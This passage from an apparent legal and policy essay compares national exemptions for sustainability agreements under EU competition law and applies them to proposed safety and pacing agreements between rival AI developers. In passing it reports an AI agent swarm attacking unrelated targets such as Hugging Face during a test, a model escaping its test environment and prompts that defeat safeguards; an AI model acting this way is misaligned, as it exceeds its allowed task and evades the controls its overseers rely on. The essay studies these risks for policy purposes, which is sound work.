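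The Regulation encourages authorities to coordinate, but mainly when they intend to intervene. An authority must inform the Commission around the time of its first formal investigative measure, and again at least 30 days before it prohibits an agreement or accepts commitments. The Regulation does not require an authority to announce that it has reassured companies about an agreement. An authority may consult the Commission on any case, and companies would benefit from asking their home authority to do so before it gives an opinion, because authorities in other countries are less likely to challenge a view the Commission has seen.

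Article 12 also creates a risk for companies that have disclosed their plans. It lets authorities exchange information, including confidential information, and use it as evidence when they apply Article 101 to the subject matter for which the first authority collected it. The studies and internal documents supporting a Greek application might therefore reach another authority examining the same agreement.

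National authorities could easily come into conflict because their attitudes differ. The German authority, the Bundeskartellamt, published a discussion paper in 2020 but did not issue a safe harbour, and Galli and Santoni describe it as wary that companies would use lax enforcement to cover up collusion. In 2022 it refused to exempt an agreement in the dairy sector, reasoning that securing adequate incomes for farmers did not directly contribute to environmental protection or animal welfare. The Commission's definition of sustainability, by contrast, includes living incomes. Companies with a favourable ACM opinion on a supply chain agreement would have reason to worry if they also sold in Germany.

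### The Commission and the risk of fines

The European Commission can take over any case by opening proceedings, which under Article 11(6) ends national authorities' power to apply Article 101 to that case. The Commission must consult any national authority already acting on the case. National authorities and courts may not contradict a Commission decision, but no equivalent rule obliges the Commission to respect a national opinion.

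The Court of Justice of the European Union held in an Austrian case, known as *Schenker*, that an authority's approval does not spare companies a fine if their agreement later proves illegal. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013), Schenker and 30 other freight companies belonged to an association that set rates for consolidated consignments by road and rail. They had made its creation in 1994 conditional on the approval of the Austrian Cartel Court, which declared it a "minor cartel" under Austrian law in 1996. A law firm specialising in competition law agreed that this made it lawful. In October 2007 the Commission announced that it had carried out surprise inspections at freight companies.

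BWB later brought proceedings in Austria. The Higher Regional Court in Vienna thought that the association had no effect on trade between member states. It also held that the companies were not at fault, because they had relied on the Cartel Court's order and on their lawyers. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a company that has infringed EU law can escape a fine because of such reliance.

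The Court held that neither a lawyer's advice nor a national competition authority's decision can give a company a legitimate expectation that its conduct complies with EU law (paragraph 43 of the judgment, reproduced in the blog post *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*, 2013). Such an expectation requires precise assurances from the competent authority. Lawyers are not an authority, and under *Tele2 Polska* national authorities have no power to decide that conduct complies with EU law.

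The Court could have chosen a milder solution. European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) reports that the Advocate General in the case considered expectations based on a state authority's statements more legitimate than those based on private legal advice. She would have let companies rely on a decision under four conditions:

- it came from an authority or court with the power to apply EU competition law
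- it took all the relevant information into account
- it was not manifestly incorrect
- the companies acted in good faith

An ACM opinion on a fully documented plan could probably have met this test. According to the European Law Blog, the Court focused instead on what the company itself should have known about the law.

In *Schenker*, the Cartel Court had examined the freight association under national law only, and the inspections came more than ten years after its order. A company that applies the Austrian deeming clause because it believes its agreement is purely local takes the same risk. If an authority later finds an effect on trade, the company's honest mistake does not exempt it from a fine. An opinion from BWB would not exempt it either, although the ruling does not clearly stop an authority from considering the opinion when it sets the amount.

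The ruling also raises a question about ACM's promise not to fine. The Court held that an authority may find an infringement without imposing a fine when a company takes part in a leniency programme, which rewards cartel members for reporting a cartel. It allowed this only "in strictly exceptional situations", such as when the company's cooperation was decisive in uncovering and ending the cartel. Companies that consulted ACM in good faith have not given that kind of help. ACM can mostly avoid the problem by declining to open a case or accepting commitments under which the companies change their agreement. The conflict arises only if ACM formally finds an infringement, and it isn't clear that the Court would then let it keep its promise.

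### A court asked to declare the agreement void

Article 6 of the Regulation lets national courts apply the ban in full, including the rule that unlawful agreements are void. Galli and Santoni point out that guidance from an authority does not bind these courts. ACM could submit written observations to a Dutch court under Article 15, and the court may ask the Commission for its opinion, but the court decides the case.

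A party to the agreement is most likely to ask for such a ruling. If one stove maker goes back to selling models without filters because they are cheaper, and the others sue it for breach of contract, its best defence is that the contract was void from the start. The other makers must then prove that the agreement meets all four exemption conditions. A letter in which ACM said it would not act shows only what ACM intended to do, so even with one, the other makers will lose if the buyers are €65 worse off.

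A Dutch opinion or Greek letter can make companies willing to sign an agreement without making it enforceable. This is a serious weakness because companies make these agreements to stop each other from undercutting them. If any member can leave whenever that becomes profitable, the agreement offers little more than a joint announcement.

The Austrian clause is stronger in court than the other two models. Courts have to apply it as law, so a purely national agreement that meets its conditions is valid between the parties. The parties must still prove that the environmental benefit is substantial, and a judge may demand more evidence than BWB did. A Commission decision under Article 10 would protect any agreement from contrary rulings by national courts, but companies cannot apply for one.

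### Customers who claim damages

Anyone who suffers a loss because companies broke Article 101 can claim compensation in a national court, even if a competition authority has taken no action or has said it will not.

Customers' claims matter most for agreements that need a relaxed fair-share condition, because buyers who are fully compensated have little to claim. ACM's policy on environmental goals is meant for agreements that leave buyers with a loss, and buyers can still claim for that loss. In the stove example, a claim for €13 million a year would remain even if a court deducted the buyers' savings on fuel and their share of the cleaner air. If the Dutch power companies had closed their coal plants under an informal promise from ACM, customers could have used ACM's own estimate of the price rise as a starting point for a claim.

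Few households would go to court over €65. The risk of a lawsuit comes from large customers, such as a chain of shops that buys thousands of units, and from organisations that collect many small claims. Sustainability agreements often concern inputs such as packaging or metals, whose buyers are companies with lawyers.

The Austrian clause again protects more than the others, within its narrow field. A purely national agreement that meets the clause's conditions is lawful, so customers have no infringement to sue over. Customers can still sue over an agreement covered by a Greek letter.

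### The three models compared

Galli and Santoni compare national schemes by their legal source, their concept of sustainability and their treatment of benefits to society. The table below adds who decides, the protection against each threat, and known use. It also classifies the Netherlands differently. Their table groups it with the Commission, as counting only benefits to consumers who overlap with the buyers, but in their text they describe ACM as having gone furthest beyond this among the authorities that rely on guidance. The table below follows their text, which fits the policy rule better. The Austrian entries on protection assume that the agreement doesn't affect trade between member states. If it does, the clause protects against none of the threats.

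| | Austria | Netherlands | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Statute, with guidelines | Policy rule | Statute for the letters, with a decision on procedure |
| Aims covered | Environmental only | Environmental and social, but the relaxed fair share is for environmental goals only | Any public interest |
| Whose benefits count | Everyone's, inside or outside Austria | The buyers'; for environmental goals also society's, if buyers get an appreciable part | Unsettled: the HCC favours a wide view, Galli and Santoni report a narrow one |
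| Who decides | The companies, then the courts; BWB may give an opinion | The companies; ACM may give an opinion | The HCC's President |
| Home authority | Strong, because the clause binds it | Strong, because ACM has announced how it will act | Moderate, because the HCC can reassess |
| Another member state's authority | Not a concern while the effects stay national | None | None |
| Commission | Not a concern while the effects stay national | None | None |
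| Court asked to declare the agreement void | Strong | None | None, though a court may consider the letter |
| Customers claiming damages | Strong | None | None, though a court may consider the letter |
| Known use | No known case | More than a dozen published reviews | No published letter |

The model that protects companies best in court covers the fewest agreements, and no company is known to have used it. The model companies do use protects them from only one authority. That is enough for plans that were probably lawful anyway and face little legal risk in court.

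Benefits to society did play a part in some Dutch cases. Galli and Santoni report that in February 2022 ACM let business associations buy electricity from a wind farm together because the gains for renewable energy and the climate outweighed the harm to competition. They also report that ACM weighed the benefits to customers and to society as a whole when it assessed the agreement between Shell and TotalEnergies on storing carbon dioxide. No authority or court elsewhere appears to have challenged either opinion. That may mean that other authorities respect ACM's judgement, or that neither agreement harmed anyone enough to provoke a complaint.

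### Different rules in different countries

Companies that operate across Europe face several of these systems at once. The British authority's 2023 guidance, which stands outside EU law, counts an agreement's climate benefits for all UK consumers, including those on unrelated markets. The Belgian guidelines of 2 April 2026 accept agreements to comply with national or EU rules that the state does not yet fully enforce. The Belgian authority also promises not to open proceedings against companies that disclosed their agreement and followed the advice they received.

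Galli and Santoni argue that such differences discourage cross-border cooperation. Companies can't design one strategy for the EU because they have to check it against each set of rules, and the growing number of overlapping guidelines raises their costs and the risk of error. They accept differences between countries for purely national agreements, where each state may make its own policy choice, but object when an agreement affects trade between member states, because authorities and courts are then supposed to apply the same Article 101. Their example is an animal welfare agreement, which might qualify under the Dutch policy but would fall outside the Austrian clause.

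The example shows how the texts differ, but it is weaker evidence of a cross-border problem. If the agreement affected trade between member states, the Austrian clause would not apply, and the Austrian authority would use the same EU conditions as the Dutch one. ACM also accepts animal welfare agreements only if buyers are fully compensated or the agreement enforces a binding rule. Galli and Santoni cite no agreement that one authority accepted and another prohibited. The harm they describe is more likely to consist of projects that companies never propose, which is hard to measure.

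One proposal is for the authorities to agree on common standards of evidence through the European Competition Network, though its informal methods depend on political will and on the Commission's readiness to intervene. Some scholars would reportedly have preferred an EU block exemption for sustainability agreements, which member states cannot adopt themselves. That would change companies' exposure to nearly every legal threat, because a block exemption binds national authorities and courts. An agreement that met its terms would be lawful everywhere in the EU, so the companies could enforce it against each other and customers would have no infringement to sue over. Authorities could still withdraw the exemption, but Article 11(4) of Regulation 1/2003 requires a national authority to notify the Commission at least 30 days before it does so.

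Regulation 1/2003 may soon change. The European Commission consulted the public on policy options from July to October 2025 and held a workshop with interested parties that December (*Revision of Regulation 1/2003*). MLex reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with member states to agree on it from 2027. Bonini (2026), in *Competition*, quotes Commissioner Teresa Ribera as wanting to address "the risk of fragmented competition law enforcement" and reports that the Commission is considering more EU-level and fewer national rules. A reform could in principle give national authorities the power they lack under *Tele2 Polska*, so that a favourable decision in one country would protect companies in the others. Given Ribera's stated aim, a reform that leaves less room for national exceptions seems more likely.

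## The safety agreements rival AI developers want to make

AI developers sell the same models in every member state, so an agreement between the largest developers would almost certainly affect trade between member states and fall under Article 101. Most of these companies are American, but the EU ban reaches any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU, as Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust*. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and customers' claims can be larger. Hua and Belfield give the example of a £14 billion claim against Mastercard in Britain, which followed a Commission decision that imposed no fine.

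Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, who researches catastrophic risk at Cambridge, examined fourteen ways AI companies might cooperate. They concluded that these need not raise serious competition concerns if the companies structure them carefully. The most drastic was OpenAI's Assist Clause, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to building highly advanced AI, and to help it instead. That situation was hypothetical, but in 2026 the heads of the leading developers began to discuss an immediate joint slowdown.

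### Why Amodei wants a joint slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI systems have started to help build their successors, so capabilities could grow faster than developers' ability to understand and control them. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two would let developers greatly reduce the risk.

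Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do without anyone's permission. Amodei conceded that some of the coordination between developers is "legally challenging". He asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

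The economic argument is the same as for the stove makers. El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026), a column in a Mexican newspaper, explains that a developer that slows down alone bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. The table below uses invented figures for two developers. Each figure is one developer's profit in billions of euros, minus its expected loss from a serious accident.

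| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 7 | 11 |
| Developer slows down | 3 | 8 |

Each developer earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. It earns 7 rather than 3 if the rival races, and 11 rather than 8 if the rival slows down. Both therefore race and earn 7, although both would earn 8 if they slowed down. They could agree to slow down, but either could then gain 3 by breaking the agreement while the other kept it, so an agreement that no court will enforce is fragile.

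The same table would fit two developers who don't care about safety and want to spend less on training, because their profits would rise if neither had to keep up with the other. A competition authority would therefore need evidence beyond the developers' wish to slow down together to conclude that they are doing it for safety.

### Four agreements to test

The proposals differ greatly in how much competition they remove. Four agreements cover the range:

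1. An information-sharing agreement, in which developers warn each other about threats, such as criminals misusing their models, and about vulnerabilities, such as a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards.
2. A testing agreement, in which developers run the same safety tests and admit outside evaluators on the same terms.
3. A release-threshold agreement, in which no developer releases a model above a set level of capability until it has put set safeguards in place.
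4. A pacing agreement, in which developers limit how fast they raise the capabilities of their models, including models they have not released.

### Sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities

Developers already share some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A US bill also addresses sharing information about AI risks.

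An information-sharing agreement does little harm to competition as long as the information is technical. A developer who learns that a certain prompt defeats its rival's safeguards can fix its own model, and learns nothing about the rival's prices or plans. But engineers may mention other things too, and Hua and Belfield list exchanges that reduce uncertainty about a competitor's behaviour among the typical restrictions by object. A warning that an unreleased model has started writing working cyberattacks is useful for safety, but rivals can also infer from it how far the model has progressed and perhaps when it will go on sale. Information on worrying capabilities is therefore the riskiest of the Forum's three categories.

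A legal duty to disclose information gives developers only limited protection from competition law. European Law Blog's *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?* discusses a case in which Portuguese banks exchanged information, only some of which consumer law required them to disclose. The Court of Justice held that an exchange required by law does not infringe Article 101 if it affects the market no more than compliance already does. But the national court found an infringement because the banks had shared more than the law required. An AI developer that reports an incident to a regulator would be in a similar position if it then told its rivals more than the regulator had published.

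An agreement to exchange only technical warnings would probably fall outside the cartel ban. Developers could reduce the remaining risk by having security staff handle the exchange and keeping commercial teams out of it.

### Common tests and outside evaluators

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. A testing agreement would make such tests regular and uniform.

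These agreements could weaken competition on safety. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential parameter on which AI companies compete, and Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on that competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good safety practice attracts recruits and customers and so pushes its rivals to copy it. That race would end if developers treated the common test as the most they had to do.

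A testing agreement could still be lawful without an exemption. Huijts, a competition lawyer, thinks that carefully structured discussions on common safety standards may be possible if they do not prevent companies from entering the market or expanding. The Commission's soft safe harbour for sustainability standards similarly requires that participation be open and that members remain free to exceed the standard. AI safety may not count as sustainability, but the Commission's general guidance on technical standards sets similar conditions. The leading developers surely hold more than 20 per cent of the market, so to qualify for the harbour they would have to show that testing does not raise prices noticeably. That should be possible, because testing is cheap compared with training a large model. Small developers would find it harder to afford, however, and a test that only the largest companies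 can afford would keep others out.

Competitors can exchange information illegally through an intermediary, as the European Law Blog post notes, and an outside evaluator could become one. An organisation that places evaluators with employee-like access inside three rival companies would know the capabilities and training plans of all three. The contracts would have to stop it from passing any of this on, even as friendly advice about what the others are doing.

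In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's follow-up, thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. This is an argument for common terms of access, because a developer may open its files more readily if its rivals must do the same.

### The car-emissions decision of 2021

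A release threshold and a pacing agreement would limit what developers make, and the Commission has punished companies for limiting technical development together. On 8 July 2021, it found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had run a cartel from 2009 to 2014.

The car makers' engineers met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared their estimates of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, even though the technology allowed it.

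The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object, relying on the treaty's ban on limiting technical development. It had never before based a cartel decision on that ban alone, without any price fixing or market sharing, so it reduced the fines by 20 per cent. Volkswagen and BMW still had to pay €875 million between them. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission also told the companies that they had been free to agree on a standard filler neck for the tank, the quality of the liquid and joint development of dosing software. A testing agreement resembles these technical standards as long as developers remain free to do more than the test requires.

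A developer defending a pacing agreement could argue that the car makers held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back one that may endanger it. This difference is real, but the treaty lists limits on technical development among its examples of anticompetitive agreements, whether or not the technology is beneficial. The developers' reasons may therefore count only under the exemption conditions, unless they cast enough doubt on whether the agreement restricts competition by object.

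The case also shows that such a cartel can seem ordinary to the people in it. Engineers held technical meetings about a shared problem and agreed on figures that suited everyone. Safety researchers from rival AI companies who meet to discuss "reasonable" precautions could end up doing the same.

### A joint release threshold

A release-threshold agreement would make customers wait for a more capable model until its developer had built the agreed safeguards. Developers could no longer win customers by releasing earlier.

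How the developers write the threshold would affect its legal treatment. If it only describes safeguards, each developer can release its model as soon as it has them, and developers still compete to build good safeguards. Such an agreement resembles a product standard, such as a rule that every stove must have a soot filter. If the agreement instead sets a date, or requires the other members' consent to a release, it resembles a limit on output. Hua and Belfield give paying a competitor to delay a launch as an example of a restriction by object. Developers who delay in exchange for their rivals' promise to delay are making a similar deal without money.

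Even the better version of the agreement would probably need an exemption, because every leading developer would promise not to sell certain products. On Hua and Belfield's reading of the exemption conditions, the safety improvement would have to outweigh what customers lose through higher prices or lower output.

The EU's AI Act makes it harder to show that the restriction is indispensable. Huijts explains that the Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and test them, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. The agreed safeguards would therefore have to go substantially further than the Act requires.

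### A pacing agreement

A pacing agreement removes the most competition of the four, because developers compete mainly on how capable their models are. It would also apply before a model reaches the market, so the loss to customers would be difficult to measure because nobody has built the products yet. Hua and Belfield note that the relevant market may also be hard to define when a product is still in research.

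The AI Act is less of an obstacle to justifying a pacing agreement than to justifying a release threshold. According to Huijts, the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on sale. The attack on Hugging Face came from this stage, so the developers could argue that their agreement covers a danger that the law does not. They therefore most need an agreement at this stage, although their legal position is also weakest there.

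A competition authority would probably start by treating the agreement as a restriction by object. The car-emissions decision shows that the Commission will act against a limit on technical development even when the companies have not fixed prices or shared markets. Hua and Belfield think companies can in theory get an exemption for such a restriction, but rarely do. The developers would also have to show that the agreement does not eliminate competition. They could point to competition on price, reliability and products built on their models, and to competition from developers outside the agreement.

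Another legal route avoids the exemption conditions. In the *Wouters* case about Dutch lawyers, the Court of Justice held that a professional body's rule fell outside the cartel ban because the body could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession. Hua and Belfield doubt that this carries over easily to AI companies, because the lawyers' rule had a public-law character. In its 2023 judgment on the European Super League, the Court also refused to apply the *Wouters* reasoning to restrictions by object. A pacing agreement between private companies would therefore probably fail on both points.

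### The dispute over a waiver

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start working on public confidence in safety.

Six days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers, and claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the same Associated Press story, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July statement signed by senior employees of several developers. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development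 and asked the government to support a global effort.

The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to a private agreement that replaces both. As of 3 October, the court had not certified a class, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026).

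The complaint's weak point is its evidence of an agreement, which consists of a public essay and several approving public replies. None of them sets limits or dates, or provides a way to check compliance. Hua and Belfield warn that the EU ban covers even partial agreements reached during negotiations and agreements that nobody carries out. The companies must still jointly intend to behave in a particular way, though. The executives agree that the industry should slow down, but they have not agreed how much each company will.

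The alleged harm is that subscribers would pay the same price for a model that improves more slowly, while the whole public would share the gain in safety. Subscribers are in the same position as the stove buyers, so a similar claim in Europe would immediately raise the fair-share condition.

The developers' requests may have grown since the essay. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver to cover conversations, and that would not necessarily let developers carry out a slowdown they had discussed.

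US enforcers are sceptical of an antitrust exemption but do not object to all coordination on safety, according to statements collected in Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety coordination and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. The department is reportedly considering updated guidance.

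President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Amodei's November essay concentrated on legislation and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing. Such a law would solve much of the antitrust problem in the US, because obeying a legal speed limit isn't conspiracy. It would help less in Europe. A US waiver would not bind the European Commission, and a US statute would not necessarily protect developers under Article 101, because the EU rule on legally required conduct developed around the laws of member states.

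### Responses in Europe

European officials have reason to see the proposal as partly out of date. Constantin says Europe turned much of what Amodei wants into law in August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. This is a fair point about testing, but Huijts's observation about internal models suggests it does not apply to pacing. The Commission may soon have to clarify how far the Act reaches. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

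The EU's competition chief, Ribera, has so far defended rivalry between AI companies. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that she also raised concerns about the need to regulate them. Competition could reduce risk by letting customers switch to a safer supplier, or by preventing everyone from depending on the same flawed model. That argument works best for risks that customers can see. Subscribers can tell if a chatbot gives bad advice, but not if a model escaped its test environment last month, and they may not switch even if they find out.

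Ribera's position suggests that the Commission would rather slow developers down by regulation than let them agree among themselves to slow down. That would leave little room for a European waiver, although her remarks do not rule out narrower cooperation. None of the three national authorities is known to have considered a safety agreement between AI developers.

### The objection that an exemption protects incumbents

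Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark expresses the fear that leading developers would use safety to hold back competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company proposing the slowdown is currently leading the race and preparing to go public. El Financiero reports a similar worry in Europe that a slowdown agreed by American laboratories would consolidate their position. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

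The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. El Financiero also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies support ambitious principles but never show that they meet them.

However, a pacing agreement does not automatically protect the companies that sign it. If only the leading developers slow down, everyone else can catch up. The leaders' position becomes safer only if outsiders are also held back, whether by regulation, by tests too expensive for small companies or by the leaders' refusal to share something outsiders need. Ferguson's remark is accurate on this point because he objected to regulation combined with an exemption.

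A slowdown that outsiders can ignore does little for safety once they reach the same capabilities. The leading developers will therefore have an honest reason to want everyone bound, and it will look the same as a wish to hold back competitors. An exemption could deal with part of this problem by covering only agreements that exempt companies below the frontier from the limits, admit any developer on equal terms and let outsiders use the tests. It could also expire after a fixed time, so that developers would have to justify their agreement again when the market has changed.

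### The objection that the law already allows safety work

Others argue that no exemption is needed because competition law doesn't prohibit genuine safety work. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, said that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption, and that companies can deliver safe products without coordinating. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, thinks existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous products. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed also rejected a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber does not state how many experts it asked, so the survey is better evidence of which arguments experts make than of how common each one is.

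For information sharing and testing, the objection is largely right, in Europe as well as in the US. The US agencies addressed a similar problem in 2014 by announcing that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered threat signatures and defensive measures, which they contrasted with information on prices, output and strategic plans. Woodward has alluded to the statement as relevant to AI.

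But the objection does not address legal uncertainty. One of the Chamber's experts who opposed an exemption admitted that companies may avoid useful cooperation for fear of legal risk. Hua and Belfield think legal uncertainty alone could deter cooperation, even if no authority ever opened an investigation. Self-assessment makes the problem worse in the EU, where a safety team that wants to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw may have to wait for its lawyers. Guidance could solve this without any new law.

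The objection is much weaker for release thresholds and pacing agreements. Mondaq's commentary concludes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or the timing of releases. *AI Pacing Agreements*, advice to companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, and that US safe harbours, including the one for joint research, would only partly protect it.

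US law may also bar companies from defending such an agreement on safety grounds. One of the Chamber's experts cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision about engineers who had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. The expert thinks that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies' powers and expertise, and that it would lead to weighing every other social goal as well. EU law allows such weighing, but only under the four exemption conditions.

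Kanter's assurance depends on the word "legitimate". Neither he nor Woodward has said whether an agreement to build less capable models for a year would be legitimate collaboration on safety or an ordinary restriction of output, and the developers' lawyers can't answer the question.

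## A statutory exemption for AI safety on the Austrian pattern

A legislature could remove the developers' uncertainty by writing an exemption for AI safety into competition law. Austria's deeming clause is a convenient model because it relaxes the fair-share condition in one sentence, which would be easy to adapt for AI, and leaves the other exemption conditions alone. A pacing agreement would still have trouble meeting those conditions. AI safety also has no unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a national parliament cannot lift the EU ban.

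### The Austrian sentence rewritten

An AI version could read as follows. It is an illustration and does not come from any legislature:

> Consumers shall also be deemed to receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits if those benefits contribute substantially to protecting the public from serious harm caused by artificial intelligence.

Like the Austrian one, the sentence would come after the four exemption conditions in section 2(1) of the *Federal Cartel Act 2005*. "Serious harm" excludes agreements about minor faults, such as rude or inaccurate answers. "Caused by artificial intelligence" should cover both a model that attacks computers on its own and a criminal who uses a model to do so. A court might hold that the criminal caused the harm in the second case, so a real statute should name both cases.

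The following figures are invented. A country has *N* = 9 million inhabitants, and *n* = 1.5 million of them subscribe to an AI model. The developers agree to hold back a more capable model for six months while they build safeguards, and each subscriber loses *c* = €40 from the delay. An accident with the model would cost the country *D* = €20 billion, spread evenly over its inhabitants. The agreement lowers the probability of the accident by Δ*p*.

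Under the ordinary test, the subscribers' share of the avoided damage, (*n*/*N*)Δ*pD*, must be at least their cost, *nc*, so Δ*p* must be at least *Nc*/*D*, or 1.8 percentage points. Under the clause, the whole country's avoided damage, Δ*pD*, must be at least *nc*, so Δ*p* must be at least *nc*/*D*, or 0.3 percentage points. Agreements that lower the risk by between 0.3 and 1.8 points therefore fail the ordinary test but pass under the clause.

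This range shrinks as AI use spreads. If 6 million people subscribed, the threshold under the clause would rise to 1.2 points, because more people would lose €40 each. But an accident with a widely used model would probably also cause harm outside Austria. BWB counts environmental benefits outside Austria, and if a court did the same for AI, *D* would be larger and the threshold lower.

### The four agreements under the clause

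To test the wording alone, assume that only national law applies.

An information-sharing agreement would gain almost nothing from the exemption. Technical warnings probably fall outside the cartel ban already. Developers can warn each other without revealing release dates or training plans, so exchanging those is not indispensable and would not qualify.

Suppose all developers agree to adopt an expensive test of whether their models help people make biological weapons, and subscription prices rise to pay for it. Subscribers get no better chatbot for their money, and the gain goes to everyone who might have been a victim. Under the clause, the developers could rely on that wider gain to justify the agreement.

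A release-threshold agreement would gain most, because customers wait longer for a better model while the public gets a safer one, and the clause resolves this conflict. Better safeguards also count fairly naturally as technical progress. The developers would still have to show that the agreed safeguards go beyond what the law requires and that adopting them alone would not be commercially viable for any developer.

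Under the clause, a pacing agreement would meet the fair-share condition if its safety benefit were large enough, but it could still fail the other three conditions.

A pacing agreement may not count as progress, because it limits technical development on purpose and section 1(2) lists such limits among the typical violations. The developers could answer that safety research is technical work too, and that a slower schedule gives it time to catch up. This answer is stronger if the agreement requires them to use the time, for instance by devoting a fixed share of their computing power to safety research. Otherwise they might spend less, and the same danger would arrive a year later. A parliament could add that preventing serious harm counts as progress, but that would relax a second exemption condition.

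The developers must also show that they could not slow down separately. They would argue that any developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others. But Holland & Knight reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and slowed development more broadly. An authority could cite this as proof that a developer can slow down without an agreement. The developers would reply that a company can survive a short pause but not a year's delay. That is plausible, but one company's pause is too little evidence to confirm or refute it.

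The limits must be no wider than the danger requires. Amodei's main worries are AI that helps build its successors and swarms of agents that attack networks. A cap on all training would be too wide, because it would also restrict models that only translate documents or predict the weather.

The condition that some competition must remain creates a dilemma. If only some developers slow down, competition survives, but the others catch up. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for a US exemption, reports testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum. He said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by only 4 to 6. American developers could therefore lose their lead if they paused for a year. Foreign developers might also slow down, since some of their progress comes from distillation (training a model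 on the outputs of a better one), but nobody can count on that.

If every leading developer in the world joins, the safety benefit is much more secure, but competition on capability stops while the agreement lasts. The developers would then have to persuade a court that competition on price and reliability is enough.

The clause would also leave the rules on dominant companies unchanged. Section 5 of the *Federal Cartel Act 2005* prohibits a dominant company from limiting technical development to the detriment of consumers, and has no exemption for sustainability. Under section 4, several companies can be jointly dominant if there is no substantial competition between them. Three or fewer companies with at least half the market, or five or fewer with at least two thirds, must prove that they are not jointly dominant. A few leading developers could meet these thresholds, and a pacing agreement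 would make it harder for them to show that they still compete. A parliament that wanted to protect pacing agreements would need to amend these sections too.

### What would show a substantial contribution to AI safety

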